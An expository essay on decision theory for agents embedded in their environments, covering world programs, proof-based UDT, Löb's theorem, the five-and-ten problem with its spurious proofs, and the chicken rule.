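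Constant programs also change what the agent's preferences are about. Since world() returns a utility, one can read it as calculating how good things actually are, without listing what might have happened. An agent that takes one box doesn't need a separate utility for the world in which it took both, because it derives the figure of 1,000 for that world by reasoning about the actual program. Nesov therefore regards the world program as the agent's preference, a fixed definition of a single number, whereas Dai keeps the programs separate from the utility function over their runs.

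The preference depends on how the number is defined as well as on its value. An agent whose preference is the bare text "1,000,000" has nothing to optimise, even if world2() would have returned the same value. One objection is that a preference should depend on what a program computes, not on how it is written. Two programs may return the same utility for every possible decision, but an agent with limited time may be able to prove useful things about only one of them, and would then act differently on what looks like the same preference. Nesov later allowed any set of axioms to define the number, which makes the idea more general but doesn't remove the difficulty.

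### The dispute over where the agent belongs

Defenders of the parametrised form say that a well-posed problem takes the agent's strategy as an input and doesn't refer to the agent anywhere else. By this standard, agent2() is an unrelated program that resembles one particular agent, and world3 is a badly written problem because its predictor should have been a call to the strategy.

Another objection to a constant program is that it can express silly problems. For example, an environment might pay a dollar if the agent's source code, read as a number, is prime. This problem doesn't test how the agent chooses, and a parametrised environment can't express it.

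Supporters of constant programs reply that nobody chooses the form of the real world. A human mind runs inside the universe it is trying to influence, and nothing in that universe marks which parts are calls to the mind. An environment can contain a copy of the agent's code with every name changed, running in an emulator inside another emulator, within a program that also contains a planet and several billion people. A correct parametrised form may exist, but that doesn't help an agent find it. *Embedded Agency* takes this side, since it denies that such an environment is a function. Supporters add that the dollar is the same whatever the agent does, so a sensible agent will notice that its choice is irrelevant and move on.

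The reply about the dollar works for an agent choosing an action, but less well for someone comparing decision theories, because one theory's code might be prime and another's composite. The same difficulty affects world2(). Suppose that agent() takes one box, and a researcher replaces it with a program that takes both. agent2() is still equivalent to the old agent, so the new agent receives 1,001,000. To give both agents the same problem, the researcher has to specify how agent2() should change when agent() does, which amounts to writing a parametrised environment.

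A parametrised environment can be converted mechanically into a constant program by writing the agent's code into the environment's input, as in world3_prime(). If the problem includes observations, agent() can return a strategy, so that the agent makes a single unconditional choice of a rule for responding to observations. The reverse conversion requires finding every part of a constant program that depends on the agent, and no mechanical procedure does that in general.

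### Recognising a hidden copy

The most obvious test for hidden references, checking for undefined names as a compiler does, does not work here. If world3 includes the full code of agent2(), every name has a definition and the program passes.

A better test would take the code of agent2() and agent() and report whether they have the same output. No program can do this correctly for every pair, because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program M, let B be the program "run M, discard the result, then return agent()". If agent() stops, then B has the same output as agent() when M stops, and no output when M runs forever. A test that worked for every pair would therefore determine whether any given M stops, which is impossible.

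Despite this result, many particular pairs of programs are easy to compare. If two programs take no input and both stop, anyone with enough time can run them and compare their outputs. In world2(), timing is a bigger obstacle than undecidability, because the agent has to decide before its own run ends and so can't wait to see what it returns.

Comparing outputs would also be the wrong test for a copy. Suppose the predictor's entire code is "return 1". The opaque box is then always full, and the agent should take both boxes for 1,001,000. But the predictor's output matches that of any agent that takes one box, so a test of outputs would count it as that agent's copy. Conversely, a piece of the environment might compute 3 − agent() in some disguised way. Its output would never equal the agent's but would depend on it completely, and a Correlator that checked only for direct equality with agent()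 would miss this dependence.

Proving that a program's output equals agent()'s is also not enough to show that the program is a copy of the agent. If agent() returns 1, Peano arithmetic proves that agent() equals the constant 1, but the constant is not a copy of the agent. For a real copy, there is presumably a proof that connects the two programs without computing either output, and that the agent can find in the time it has. But then what the agent can treat as dependent on its choice varies with its resources and with how the environment is written.

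It is unclear how general the agent's methods have to be. The discussion under *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* considers whether the agent might need only to run code and compare source texts. One objection is that an agent too weak to evaluate f() or g() should still know that f() + g() equals g() + f(), which seems to require a theorem prover with the laws of addition. The proposer derived the commutative law by comparing the recursive definitions of two functions, but conceded that the agent would need to do this with arbitrary pieces of code, including code that appears nowhere in its environment.

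Undecidability therefore affects both representations, though at different points. Someone who invents a story about a predictor decides where the copies are and can write a parametrised environment without testing anything, but someone who starts with a finished universe has to search it for copies and can miss one without getting an error message. Missing a copy produces a program like world3, where even a perfect calculation that holds agent2() fixed will recommend taking both boxes. An agent that overlooks the copy in world2() loses just as much money, but world2() still states its problem correctly, and a better reasoner could get the million from the same code.

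The same task remains in more recent formulations. Under functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's theory, the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) describes the usual definition as opaque, with its unusual counterfactuals and ties to mathematical logic, and restates the theory as a search over programs, given a computable representation of the environment. This version is easier to follow, but if the representation is a constant program, the search still requires a way to determine which parts of it change when one candidate program replaces another.

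## Why a proof-searching agent needs the environment's code

Slepnev proposed in 2010 that an agent inside a constant program search for proofs of how the outcome depends on its choice, and Soares and Fallenstein published another version in 2015. In both versions, the agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs a, the environment returns o", so it needs a definition of the environment that it can reason about in a formal theory.

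### A search up to a maximum proof length

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, agent() can read the source code of both itself and world(). It chooses an action in three steps:

1. Go through every text up to a fixed maximum length and check whether it is a valid proof, for example in Peano arithmetic.
2. Whenever a proof ends in a sentence of the form "agent() = a → world() = u", record the action a and the utility u.
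3. When the texts run out, return the action with the highest recorded utility.

The search always ends, because only finitely many texts fit within the maximum length. If the agent has recorded nothing by then, it needs a default, such as a random action.

In world(), the program for Newcomb's problem, an output of 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both. To prove the conditional for taking one box, assume that agent() = 1. Since 1 ≠ 2, the opaque box holds 1,000,000 and world() adds nothing to it. Assuming that agent() = 2 gives an empty opaque box and an extra 1,000. PA therefore proves both of these:

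agent() = 1 → world() = 1,000,000

agent() = 2 → world() = 1,000

The proofs are short, and neither depends on how agent() works. In both, "agent()" is the name of some number that appears twice in the code. The agent records both pairs and returns 1, and world() returns 1,000,000.

### Why the conditional for the chosen action is true

The agent takes one box, so the conditional about taking both boxes is true only because its "if" part, "agent() = 2", is false. The conditional about taking one box has a true "if" part, because the agent returns 1. If PA's axioms are true, as nearly everyone assumes, then everything PA proves is true, including this conditional, so world() returns 1,000,000. The same reasoning applies to whichever action the agent chooses.

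It also explains why the agent doesn't normally find two different utilities for one action. Suppose the agent proved that taking both boxes yields 1,000 and also 2,000. It would follow that agent() ≠ 2, and one more step would give "agent() = 2 → world() = 1,000,000,000", because a false statement implies anything. If the maximum proof length left room for that step, the agent would record a billion and take both boxes, so PA would have proved a false statement, agent() ≠ 2.

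The agent can't easily work out its own decision during the search either. PA can prove agent() = 1 by writing out the whole run, but that proof would contain every text the search examined, so it would be far longer than the maximum. The agent also can't conclude that it will choose the first action just because it has found 1,000,000 for that action and 1,000 for the second. The rest of the search might find a higher figure for the second action. Without finishing the search, the agent could be sure this won't happen only by assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

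None of this guarantees anything about the actions the agent rejects. A commenter on Slepnev's post described an environment that returns 1,000 if agent() = 1 and 5 otherwise. Suppose an adviser tells the agent that action 1 leads to 1 and action 2 leads to 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both of the adviser's conditionals are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. The agent therefore needs conditionals that are not just true but follow from the environment's definition, and a proof is one way to check that they do.

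Another commenter tried to add the agent's rule of choice to the theory as an axiom: the agent does not take an action if another action leads to higher utility. This makes the theory inconsistent. In Newcomb's problem the axiom gives agent() ≠ 2, so "agent() = 2 → world() = 1,000,000,000" follows because its premise is false. Since a billion is more than a million, applying the axiom again gives agent() ≠ 1. The rule therefore has to be part of the agent's program, which acts when it has found a proof, rather than one of the axioms.

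### A search from the best outcome to the worst

Soares and Fallenstein put no limit on the length of the proofs. Their procedure, proof-based UDT, takes a quoted description of the environment, ⌜E()⌝, and a quoted description of the agent, ⌜A()⌝. It also has a finite list of actions and a finite list of outcomes in order of preference.

```
def UDT(E, A):
    for o in outcomes:         # best to worst
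        for a in actions:
            if PA proves "A() = a → E() = o":
                return a
    return actions[0]
```

Slepnev's agent collects all the pairs it can find and then compares them, whereas this procedure stops at the first proof. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* explains that stopping there is justified because the search tries the best outcomes first, so the action it returns leads to the best outcome the agent can prove it will get.

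In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the actions are C (cooperate) and D (defect). The environment runs A() twice and looks up the payoff. Assuming A() = C makes both players cooperate, for 2, and assuming A() = D makes both defect, for 1. Let A() be the procedure itself, applied to E() and to its own description, which Kleene's theorem makes possible. The search then goes like this:

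| Outcome | Is "A() = C → E() = outcome" provable? | Is "A() = D → E() = outcome" provable? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes, so the search returns C | No, but the search has already stopped |
| 1 | No | Yes, but the search has already stopped |
| 0 | No | No |

The "no" entries need an argument, because an outcome can look impossible without this showing that PA can't prove an action leads to it. PA proves that C leads to 2, so if it also proved that C leads to 3, it would prove A() ≠ C. But C with 3 is the first pair the search tries, so the search would return C, and PA would have proved something false. If PA proved that D leads to 3, it would likewise prove A() ≠ D, and the search would return D. If PA proved any other wrong pairing, it would also prove that the agent does not take that action. PA could then prove that the action leads to 3, which has already been ruled out.

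This argument relies on A() being the search procedure. When the procedure evaluates some other program, proofs with false antecedents can mislead it.

In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein run the search on a harder kind of blackmail. The researcher who threatens to release a virus now has the agent's original source code, and the agent may have changed since. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 for no blackmail, −100 for paying and −150 for refusing after the virus is out. The search starts with 0 and finds no proof that paying leads to 0, but it finds a proof that refusing does, because the program the researcher studied would refuse too, so the researcher never releases the virus. The procedure returns "refuse" without a separate step for finding the researcher's copy of the agent.

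### The argument for supplying code

Together with Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs*, these papers give an argument for representing the environment as code:

- To choose well, an agent must compare its action with actions it will not take.
- It can't rely on simulation for this, because simulating an environment that contains the agent may never end.
- It can't rely on replacing the visible calls to itself, because a predictor may run an equivalent program under another name.
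- It can search for proofs instead, but only about things that its formal language can name.

The agent must be given the environment as a definition from which it can derive sentences like "A() = a → E() = o".

It is hard to dispute that actions need to be compared. An agent that meets the same problem many times could try each action and record the results, but this doesn't help with a problem it meets only once. An agent could also follow a fixed rule without comparing actions itself, but then whoever wrote the rule had to compare them.

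#### Running the environment

If agent() runs the environment, world(), to find out what happens, world() calls agent(), which runs world() again, and no call ever returns. A time limit ends the run but leaves the agent without an answer. Slepnev's search avoids the loop because it reads the text of world() without running it. In a comment on *Controlling Constant Programs*, the pseudonymous Perplexed wrote that an important technical advantage of a theorem prover over a simulator is better control over non-termination.

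An agent can safely simulate any part of its environment that never calls the agent or an equivalent program, such as the code for the weather. Simulating the whole environment would be circular, and an agent that is part of its environment also lacks the resources to run all of it step by step. *Embedded Agency* observes that agents such as AIXI, which stand outside their environments, have to be larger than those environments.

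A proof about a program can be much shorter than the program's run. If a program adds 1 to a counter a trillion times before it reads the agent's action, a proof by induction in PA can establish the total in a few lines. But running a program can also be quicker than finding a proof about its output, and one of Slepnev's commenters thought it usually is.

#### Replacing the calls

The most practical objection is that the agent could run the environment with each call to itself replaced by a fixed action. This avoids a loop because the agent is no longer in the program. A commenter named Drahflow asked what was wrong with this approach in response to *Controlling Constant Programs*, and Nesov pointed to world2(), where the predictor runs agent2() instead of agent(). When Slepnev was asked what his own algorithm adds when the calls are easy to find, he answered, "Admittedly, not much." He had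 wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider other actions.

The two methods also fail differently. In world2(), replacing only the visible call gives a wrong answer with no sign of an error. A proof search must also prove that agent2() = agent(), and then the derivation goes as before. If it can't find that proof and can't compute agent2() directly, it can prove only that taking one box yields either 1,000,000 or 0. It then records nothing and falls back on its default. That may lose just as much money, but it doesn't come from a false assumption about the box.

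Replacing calls also has a physical version. Another of Slepnev's commenters had once thought of a decision as taking the state of the world at the moment of choice, swapping the agent for a version that has decided on some action, and letting the laws of physics run. This gives a definite future for every action. But when the agent faces a physical copy of itself, the swap changes only one of the two, so the method recommends defecting.

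In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) uses a universe U that returns a utility depending only on the agent's action. He concedes that one could then evaluate every possible policy π correctly by searching for proofs of "π(U) = a → U(π) = u". He instead searches for proofs about the agent A itself because he wants to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by logical deduction.

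The argument therefore applies only when the agent has the finished code and nobody has marked where its choice enters.

#### What a formal language can name

The language of Peano arithmetic (PA) has no symbols for boxes or predictors, so a proof search can reach a conclusion about E() only if PA has some definition of E(). Source code is a convenient way to give that definition because a single number can encode it.

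But a definition does not have to be a program. In Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the universe can call a device that correctly answers whether any given program stops. No ordinary program can do this, but PA can still define what such a universe returns, because "this program stops" can be written as a statement about numbers. The argument therefore supports giving the agent a formal definition of the environment, which is a weaker requirement than an algorithm.

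Code that correctly describes the environment is also not sufficient, because PA may be unable to prove what an action would lead to. Benson-Tilsen has to assume separately that his universe is transparent, meaning that whenever an action would lead to a certain utility, PA can prove that if the agent takes that action, it gets that utility.

### A graph with a node for the algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein consider a different representation, based on Pearl's causal graphs. For the copy problem, their logical graph adds a node for the algorithm A(), with arrows to both players' actions. To evaluate cooperation, one sets the new node to "cooperate" and works out the effects, which now include the opponent's cooperation.

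The graph also handles an opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The opponent's action depends on A() and on a random variable X. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · 0 = 1.6, while defecting has an expected payoff of 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = 1.4. This is an advantage over proof-based UDT, which looks for proofs of definite outcomes and has trouble with random ones.

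However, someone has to draw the graph, and even in an ordinary causal graph they have to represent the agent's action as a single node, although it comes from many transistors or neurons. For a logical graph, they must also separate the algorithm from the hardware that runs it and identify every place the same algorithm appears. Finding all the exact copies would still not be enough, because the 80% opponent is not an exact copy.

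It is also unclear how a change should spread through the graph. If the algorithm's node changes, a program that calls A() changes too. But the environment may contain another agent that bases its decision on a rough model of A(), or a program that correlates with A() without referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general rule for these cases.

Soares and Fallenstein prefer proof search because the environment is already an algorithm that contains the agent. A method for working out what "A() = a" implies about every other algorithm could be applied directly to E(), without the graph. In their longer paper, they add that however the environment embeds the agent, some formal proof will identify it and describe the consequences of its choice. This claim is too strong, because PA can't prove every true statement that two programs have the same output. A copy of the agent can therefore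 be hidden well enough that no proof connects it to the agent. Proof search does offer a precise rule for which connections count, namely the ones PA can prove.

### What the search costs

A maximum proof length makes the search possible in principle, but it would still take far too long to run. If proofs use 50 different symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols, and real proofs in PA are much longer. One of Slepnev's commenters doubted that the search could handle even the toy version of Newcomb's problem. Slepnev agreed that it was "completely impractical" and suggested that a more realistic agent might take proofs from outside sources, such as books on game theory, and only check them.

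Without a maximum proof length, an ordinary computer can't carry out the search. In the copy problem, the agent first looks for a proof that C leads to 3. There isn't one, so the search runs forever and never reaches the pair C and 2. Running all the searches in parallel doesn't help, because an agent that found a proof for 2 still wouldn't know whether a proof for 3 would turn up later. The procedure therefore needs a halting oracle, as in Slepnev's 2011 model. To find out whether a sentence is provable, the agent uses the oracle to check whether a program that searches for a proof of it would ever stop.

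Soares and Fallenstein consider this forgivable because they intend the procedure to define choosing the best action. This defence is fair if the definition picks out the right action, but some true conditionals have no proof even with an oracle. For example, the environment in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* returns 5 for every action except action 1, for which it returns 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not.

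Assuming PA is consistent, action 1 leads to 10 in this environment and action 2 leads to 5. Proof-based UDT can't prove that action 1 leads to 10, because PA can't prove its own consistency. It can prove that action 2 leads to 5, so it takes action 2. An agent that uses a stronger theory, such as PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, gets the 10. But the same problem arises for that agent in an environment whose payoff depends on whether the stronger theory is consistent.

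A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested letting the agent use unproved assumptions. The agent would look for proofs of "if X and agent() = a, then world() = u", for any sentence X, and average the utilities, giving each a weight that shrinks as X gets longer. This fails because X can be a falsehood such as "0 = 1", which makes the conditional provable for every utility, however high, so the agent learns nothing from the average.

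### Schwarz's question about the supposition

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why an agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood. In Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory, the agent supposes that a certain function gives an output it does not give. Schwarz proposes that she instead suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem, which could have been true, since some possible agents do choose A. He found no explanation in the paper of why she should hold fixed that she follows functional decision theory.

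A proof-searching agent has its own source code, and "agent() = 2" is a statement about what that code returns. To suppose that it is another kind of agent, it has to set that code aside and work out what else would be different, which depends on how the forecast is made. If the predictor read the agent's code, a different agent would have received a different forecast, and Schwarz's supposition can favour taking one box, though Schwarz himself takes both. If the forecast instead comes from agent2(), a program that somebody wrote independently and that happens to be equivalent to agent(), another agent in the same position would face the same agent2(). The forecast then stays fixed, and taking both boxes yields 1,000 more.

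The mathematical supposition gives the same answer in both cases, provided PA can prove that the programs are equivalent. Anyone who thinks a coincidental match gives the agent no control over the contents of the box will see this as a defect. Schwarz's version is also easy to formalise, because running a parametrised environment on a different strategy computes what another kind of agent would get. The drawback, as usual with parametrised environments, is that somebody has to decide in advance which parts of the world would vary with the agent.

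Schwarz also worries that the supposition implies too much. Mathematicians accept any consequence they can derive from an assumption, including a contradiction, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If functional decision theory in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. He adds that in versions that use probabilities, an agent that is certain of both the axioms of arithmetic and something they refute no longer has coherent probabilities.

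He sets aside the difference between truth and provability, saying it won't help, but it does help Slepnev's agent, at least in Newcomb's problem. The sentence "agent() = 2" is false, but the agent can't derive a billion-dollar payoff from it without first proving it false, and the obvious proof is too long for the search. An agent that found a short proof of agent() ≠ 2 could derive that payoff.

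## Proofs about actions the agent does not take

If a proof-searching agent proves that it will not take some action, every conditional about that action follows, so the agent can't use those conditionals to judge the action. Slepnev's limit on proof length may not prevent this. The obvious proof requires writing out the agent's whole run, which seems to put it over the limit, but there can be a much shorter proof that uses a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

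### Löb's theorem

Let □P mean "PA proves P". If PA's axioms are true, everything PA proves is true, so □P → P holds for every sentence P. One might expect PA to prove all of these conditionals, but Löb showed that it proves □P → P only when it also proves P:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

PA can prove this result about itself, which gives the formula □(□P → P) → □P.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin, as an article in the review Inference explains. Henkin had asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to "PA proves H" is provable. PA proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

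The proof of the theorem uses a similar sentence L, built so that PA proves L ↔ (□L → P). Assume that PA proves □P → P.

1. If PA proves L, it also proves □L → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If PA proves L, it also proves □L, by checking the proof of L. Together with step 1, this means that it proves P.
3. PA can follow steps 1 and 2, so it proves □L → □P. With the assumption, this gives □L → P.
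4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. It therefore proves □L, and by step 3 it proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The environment E() returns 5 if the agent's action A() is 5, and 10 if it is 10. The agent is an instance of the design that Benson-Tilsen studies. For each action a, it goes through the possible utilities u in a fixed order, uses a halting oracle to check whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if A() = a, then E() = u", and keeps the first u for which PA does.

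```
def A():
    v5  = first u in [5, 0, 10] where PA proves "A() = 5 → E() = u"
    v10 = first u in [0, 5, 10] where PA proves "A() = 10 → E() = u"
    return 5 if v5 > v10 else 10
```

PA can prove from the environment's code that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, so the agent should take the ten. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then E() = 5, and if A() = 10 then E() = 0".

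1. Suppose PA proves P. Then it proves "A() = 10 → E() = 0". Since 0 comes first in the list for ten, v10 is 0.
2. PA proves "A() = 5 → E() = 5" from the environment's code, and 5 comes first in the list for five, so v5 is 5.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5, and so does the environment.
4. P is therefore true. Its first half is true because both parts are true, and its second half is true because A() = 10 is false.

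These steps use only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out and prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. So the supposition in step 1 is true, and the agent takes the $5.

At step 4, the proof makes its own conclusion true. "Ten leads to 0" is wrong as a description of the environment. As an "if … then" sentence, it is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent doesn't take the ten because PA proves the sentence. Although this looks circular, PA never assumes P, and everything it proves here is true. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof and points out that the error is stable, so more thinking will not correct it. The LessWrong entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* calls an evaluation of an action a spurious counterfactual if it is unduly low and provable only because it is self-fulfilling.

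A wrong belief about a rejected action is not always harmful. *Embedded Agency* describes a person who knows she will take the $10 and can explain taking the $5 only by supposing that she has gone blind. Her prediction is absurd, but she still gets the $10. The formal agent's absurd prediction is harmful because it is about the action the agent should have taken.

### When the agent finds the spurious proof

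The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the step from "PA proves P" to "the agent acts on P". The agent's search might first find a different proof that favours taking the $10, and the agent cannot easily rule this out in advance. If the agent instead searches only for a proof of P, its programmer has practically told it to take the $5.

This is a good objection if nobody has specified the search order. Benson-Tilsen marks the same steps in his own derivation and notes that if they were always available, the agent could prove just as easily that it takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent. In the code above, the two lists specify the order. If 10 came first in the list for ten, the agent would record 10 and take the larger bill.

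The agent in *Embedded Agency* avoids the objection in another way. It spends some time looking for any proof of a pair of conditionals in which taking the $5 does better than taking the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Proofs that favour the $10 don't stop the search, so with enough time the agent always takes the $5. The paper describes this design as having "slightly cheated", because the agent treats the two actions differently.

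A more natural agent would try short proofs first and act on the first pair of conditionals it finds. It takes the $10 here because the correct proofs are very short. But in a more complicated environment, the correct proofs may not be the shortest. Suppose E() does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A correct proof has to account for the calculation, but a spurious proof can leave it out because it concerns a case that never arises.

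Slepnev makes this point in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), where he credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. He adds that if the long calculation ends in 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the $5 because of a spurious proof and be right by luck.

Slepnev's main example is an agent that accepts proofs from a separate program, Q. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. If Q supplies a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem itself. Let X be the sentence "action 1 leads to 5, and any other action leads to at most 5". Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X. If X has a proof, Q will find it, the agent will take action 1, and X will be true. By Löb's theorem, X does have a proof, so the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

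Slepnev had earlier suggested that a realistic agent might get its proofs from books and only check them. The example shows that checking is not enough, because whoever selects the proofs can steer the agent using only valid ones.

### Avoiding comparisons, adding chance and measuring proofs

Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013) traces the problem to the comparison between actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a given goal. Such an agent relies on a single conditional, about the action it actually takes. The "if" part of that conditional is true, so a spurious proof can't mislead the agent. If the goal is "get at least 7", it takes the $10.

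The drawback is that somebody has to set the goal. With a goal of 4, the agent may take the $5, and with a goal of 11, it can't prove anything useful. Fallenstein also considers a "meliorizer", which has a fallback action and departs from it only if it proves that another action does better. This is closer to how a realistic agent might work, but to depart from the fallback, it has to evaluate an action it then doesn't take. If the fallback is taking the $10, a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields 1 and taking the $5 yields 5 can still lead it to take the $5.

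Another suggestion is that an agent can never be certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. *Embedded Agency* replies that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the usual way in the 95% case. One can also force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. If it plays similar games often enough, it may learn what each action yields.

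But an agent that sometimes acts at random learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it follows a policy. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An occasional random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would not hire it if its policy were to steal. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev raises another problem with randomness, which is that copies of the agent would need correlated random variables. He objects that this is unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

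A reader of that post proposed that the agent discard "if P then Q" whenever a disproof of P or a proof of Q is shorter than the shortest proof of the conditional. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on details of the proof system that nobody knows how to describe in general.

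*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* points to a worse difficulty, in the environment where the payoff of action 1 depends on whether PA is consistent (10 if it is, 0 if not). The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA can reason as follows:

- Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 leads to 10.
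- PA can therefore prove that the agent takes action 1 and that the environment returns 10.
- The environment returns 10 for action 1 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
- By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the environment returns 0.

So PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", although PA is consistent and action 1 would intuitively yield 10. PA cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1, because that would require proving that some sentence is unprovable, which would imply that PA is consistent. It also cannot prove that the environment returns 0, because that is false. The test therefore has no shorter proof that would let it reject the conditional.

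### Searching from the best outcome to the worst

Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based UDT amounts to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's kind of agent with a goal that starts high and drops one step at a time. The goal therefore doesn't have to be chosen in advance, but a spurious proof might still stop the search too early.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that this can't happen when the procedure analyses itself. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a. Then PA also proves that a leads to the best outcome, because it proves that a leads to everything. The search will therefore stop in its first round, with one of two results:

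- It returns a. PA has then proved something false, namely that the agent doesn't take a.
- It returns another action b, because PA proves that b leads to the best outcome. The agent really takes b, so the conditional has a true "if" part, and the agent really gets the best outcome.

If PA proves only truths, the first result is impossible and the second does no harm. The remaining possibility is that PA doesn't prove A() ≠ a for any action a. In that case PA proves no conditional merely because it can refute the "if" part, and the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove it will get.

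In the five-and-ten problem, the procedure first looks for a proof that some action leads to 10. It uses the environment's code to prove that taking the ten does. A spurious proof that taking the ten leads to 0 would not matter, because the search would stop before looking for it.

### The chicken rule

Slepnev and Nesov's 2011 model keeps the comparison between actions but adds a step before it. The agent uses its halting oracle to find out what S, a formal theory such as PA, proves.

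```
def A():
    for a in actions:
        if S proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    for a in actions:
        find some u such that S proves "A() = a → E() = u"
        if there is none: give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first loop is the chicken rule. If S proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent takes it at once. Nesov gave an explicit version in April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev described the rule as playing chicken with the universe.

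The model comes with an optimality claim. Suppose S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, and suppose that for each action a it proves "A() = a → E() = u" for some utility u. Then the agent takes the action with the highest provable utility, and gets that utility. The proof has three steps:

1. S does not prove A() ≠ a for any action. If it did, the agent would return the first such action it tested, and S would have proved a falsehood about that action.
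2. S proves only one utility for each action. If it proved two different ones for a, it would follow that A() ≠ a, which step 1 rules out.
3. The agent therefore finds that one utility for each action and returns the action with the highest. Since S is sound, the conditional for this action is true, and the environment returns the utility it names.

In Newcomb's problem, S proves the same two conditionals that Slepnev's earlier agent found, so the agent takes one box. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent finds that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, so it takes the ten. The order in which it looks for proofs no longer matters.

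Löb's theorem doesn't produce the spurious proof here. Suppose S proved P, the statement that taking five leads to 5 and taking ten leads to 0. S also proves that taking ten leads to 10, so it would prove A() ≠ 10. The agent would then take the ten, unless S had also ruled out five and the agent tested five first. S therefore can't derive "the agent takes five" from "S proves P", so it has no proof of □P → P, which Löb's theorem requires.

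#### What the rule requires of the theory

The post originally said that breaking the rule would make S inconsistent, and a reader corrected this to "unsound". If S proves A() ≠ a and the agent takes a, then S has proved something false, but it may not also have proved A() = a. To prove that, S might have to prove that the agent's tests of earlier actions failed, which means proving that certain sentences are unprovable.

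Readers worked out which assumptions about S guarantee that it doesn't prove a two-action agent avoids a given action. For the first action the agent tests, the consistency of S is enough. For the second, S must remain consistent after one adds the axiom "S is consistent".

S also can't prove which action the agent will take. If S proved that the agent takes one box, it would also prove that the agent does not take both, and the agent would then take both. The argument that the agent takes one box is made in a different theory, so this limit on S does not undermine it, though one reader thought it did. If S is PA, the argument can be carried out in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. The agent consults only PA, so what ZFC proves about the agent doesn't affect its choice.

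#### Versions with length limits and formulas

Agents with limited searches came before agents with oracles. According to a comment under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the oracle was mostly a way to remove the arbitrary limit. Slepnev called such a limit a "magic constant" because nothing in the environment's code determines what it should be.

The chicken rule also works with limits on proof length if the agent searches for longer proofs of A() ≠ a than of conditionals. The agent needs the extra length because combining two conflicting conditionals into a proof of A() ≠ a takes a few more lines. With these limits, the agent's run is finite, so PA can prove what the agent does. If PA proved A() ≠ a within the limit and the agent took a, PA would also prove A() = a. In this version, the consistency of PA is therefore enough to rule out such a proof of A()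 ≠ a.

A formula of arithmetic can also define the agent, without a program, by using "PA proves" in place of a call to an oracle. The formula refers to itself through its own code number. The agent has two actions, C and D. If PA proves that the agent takes one action, the agent takes the other. Otherwise, it takes C if PA proves that C leads to a higher utility than D, and takes D if PA does not. If PA remains consistent after adding the axiom that PA is consistent, the agent never has to use the first rule, known as playing chicken, and it cooperates with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

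#### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he thinks it unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule. This is a fair worry about an agent that is supposed to reason well, but he proves that, for a simple class of agents, only this kind of strategy guarantees the best result. Searching from the best outcome down is a strategy of the same kind, because a proof that the agent won't take an action makes that action look as good as possible.

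The rule is harder to adapt to probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal, a quantity above zero but smaller than every positive real number.

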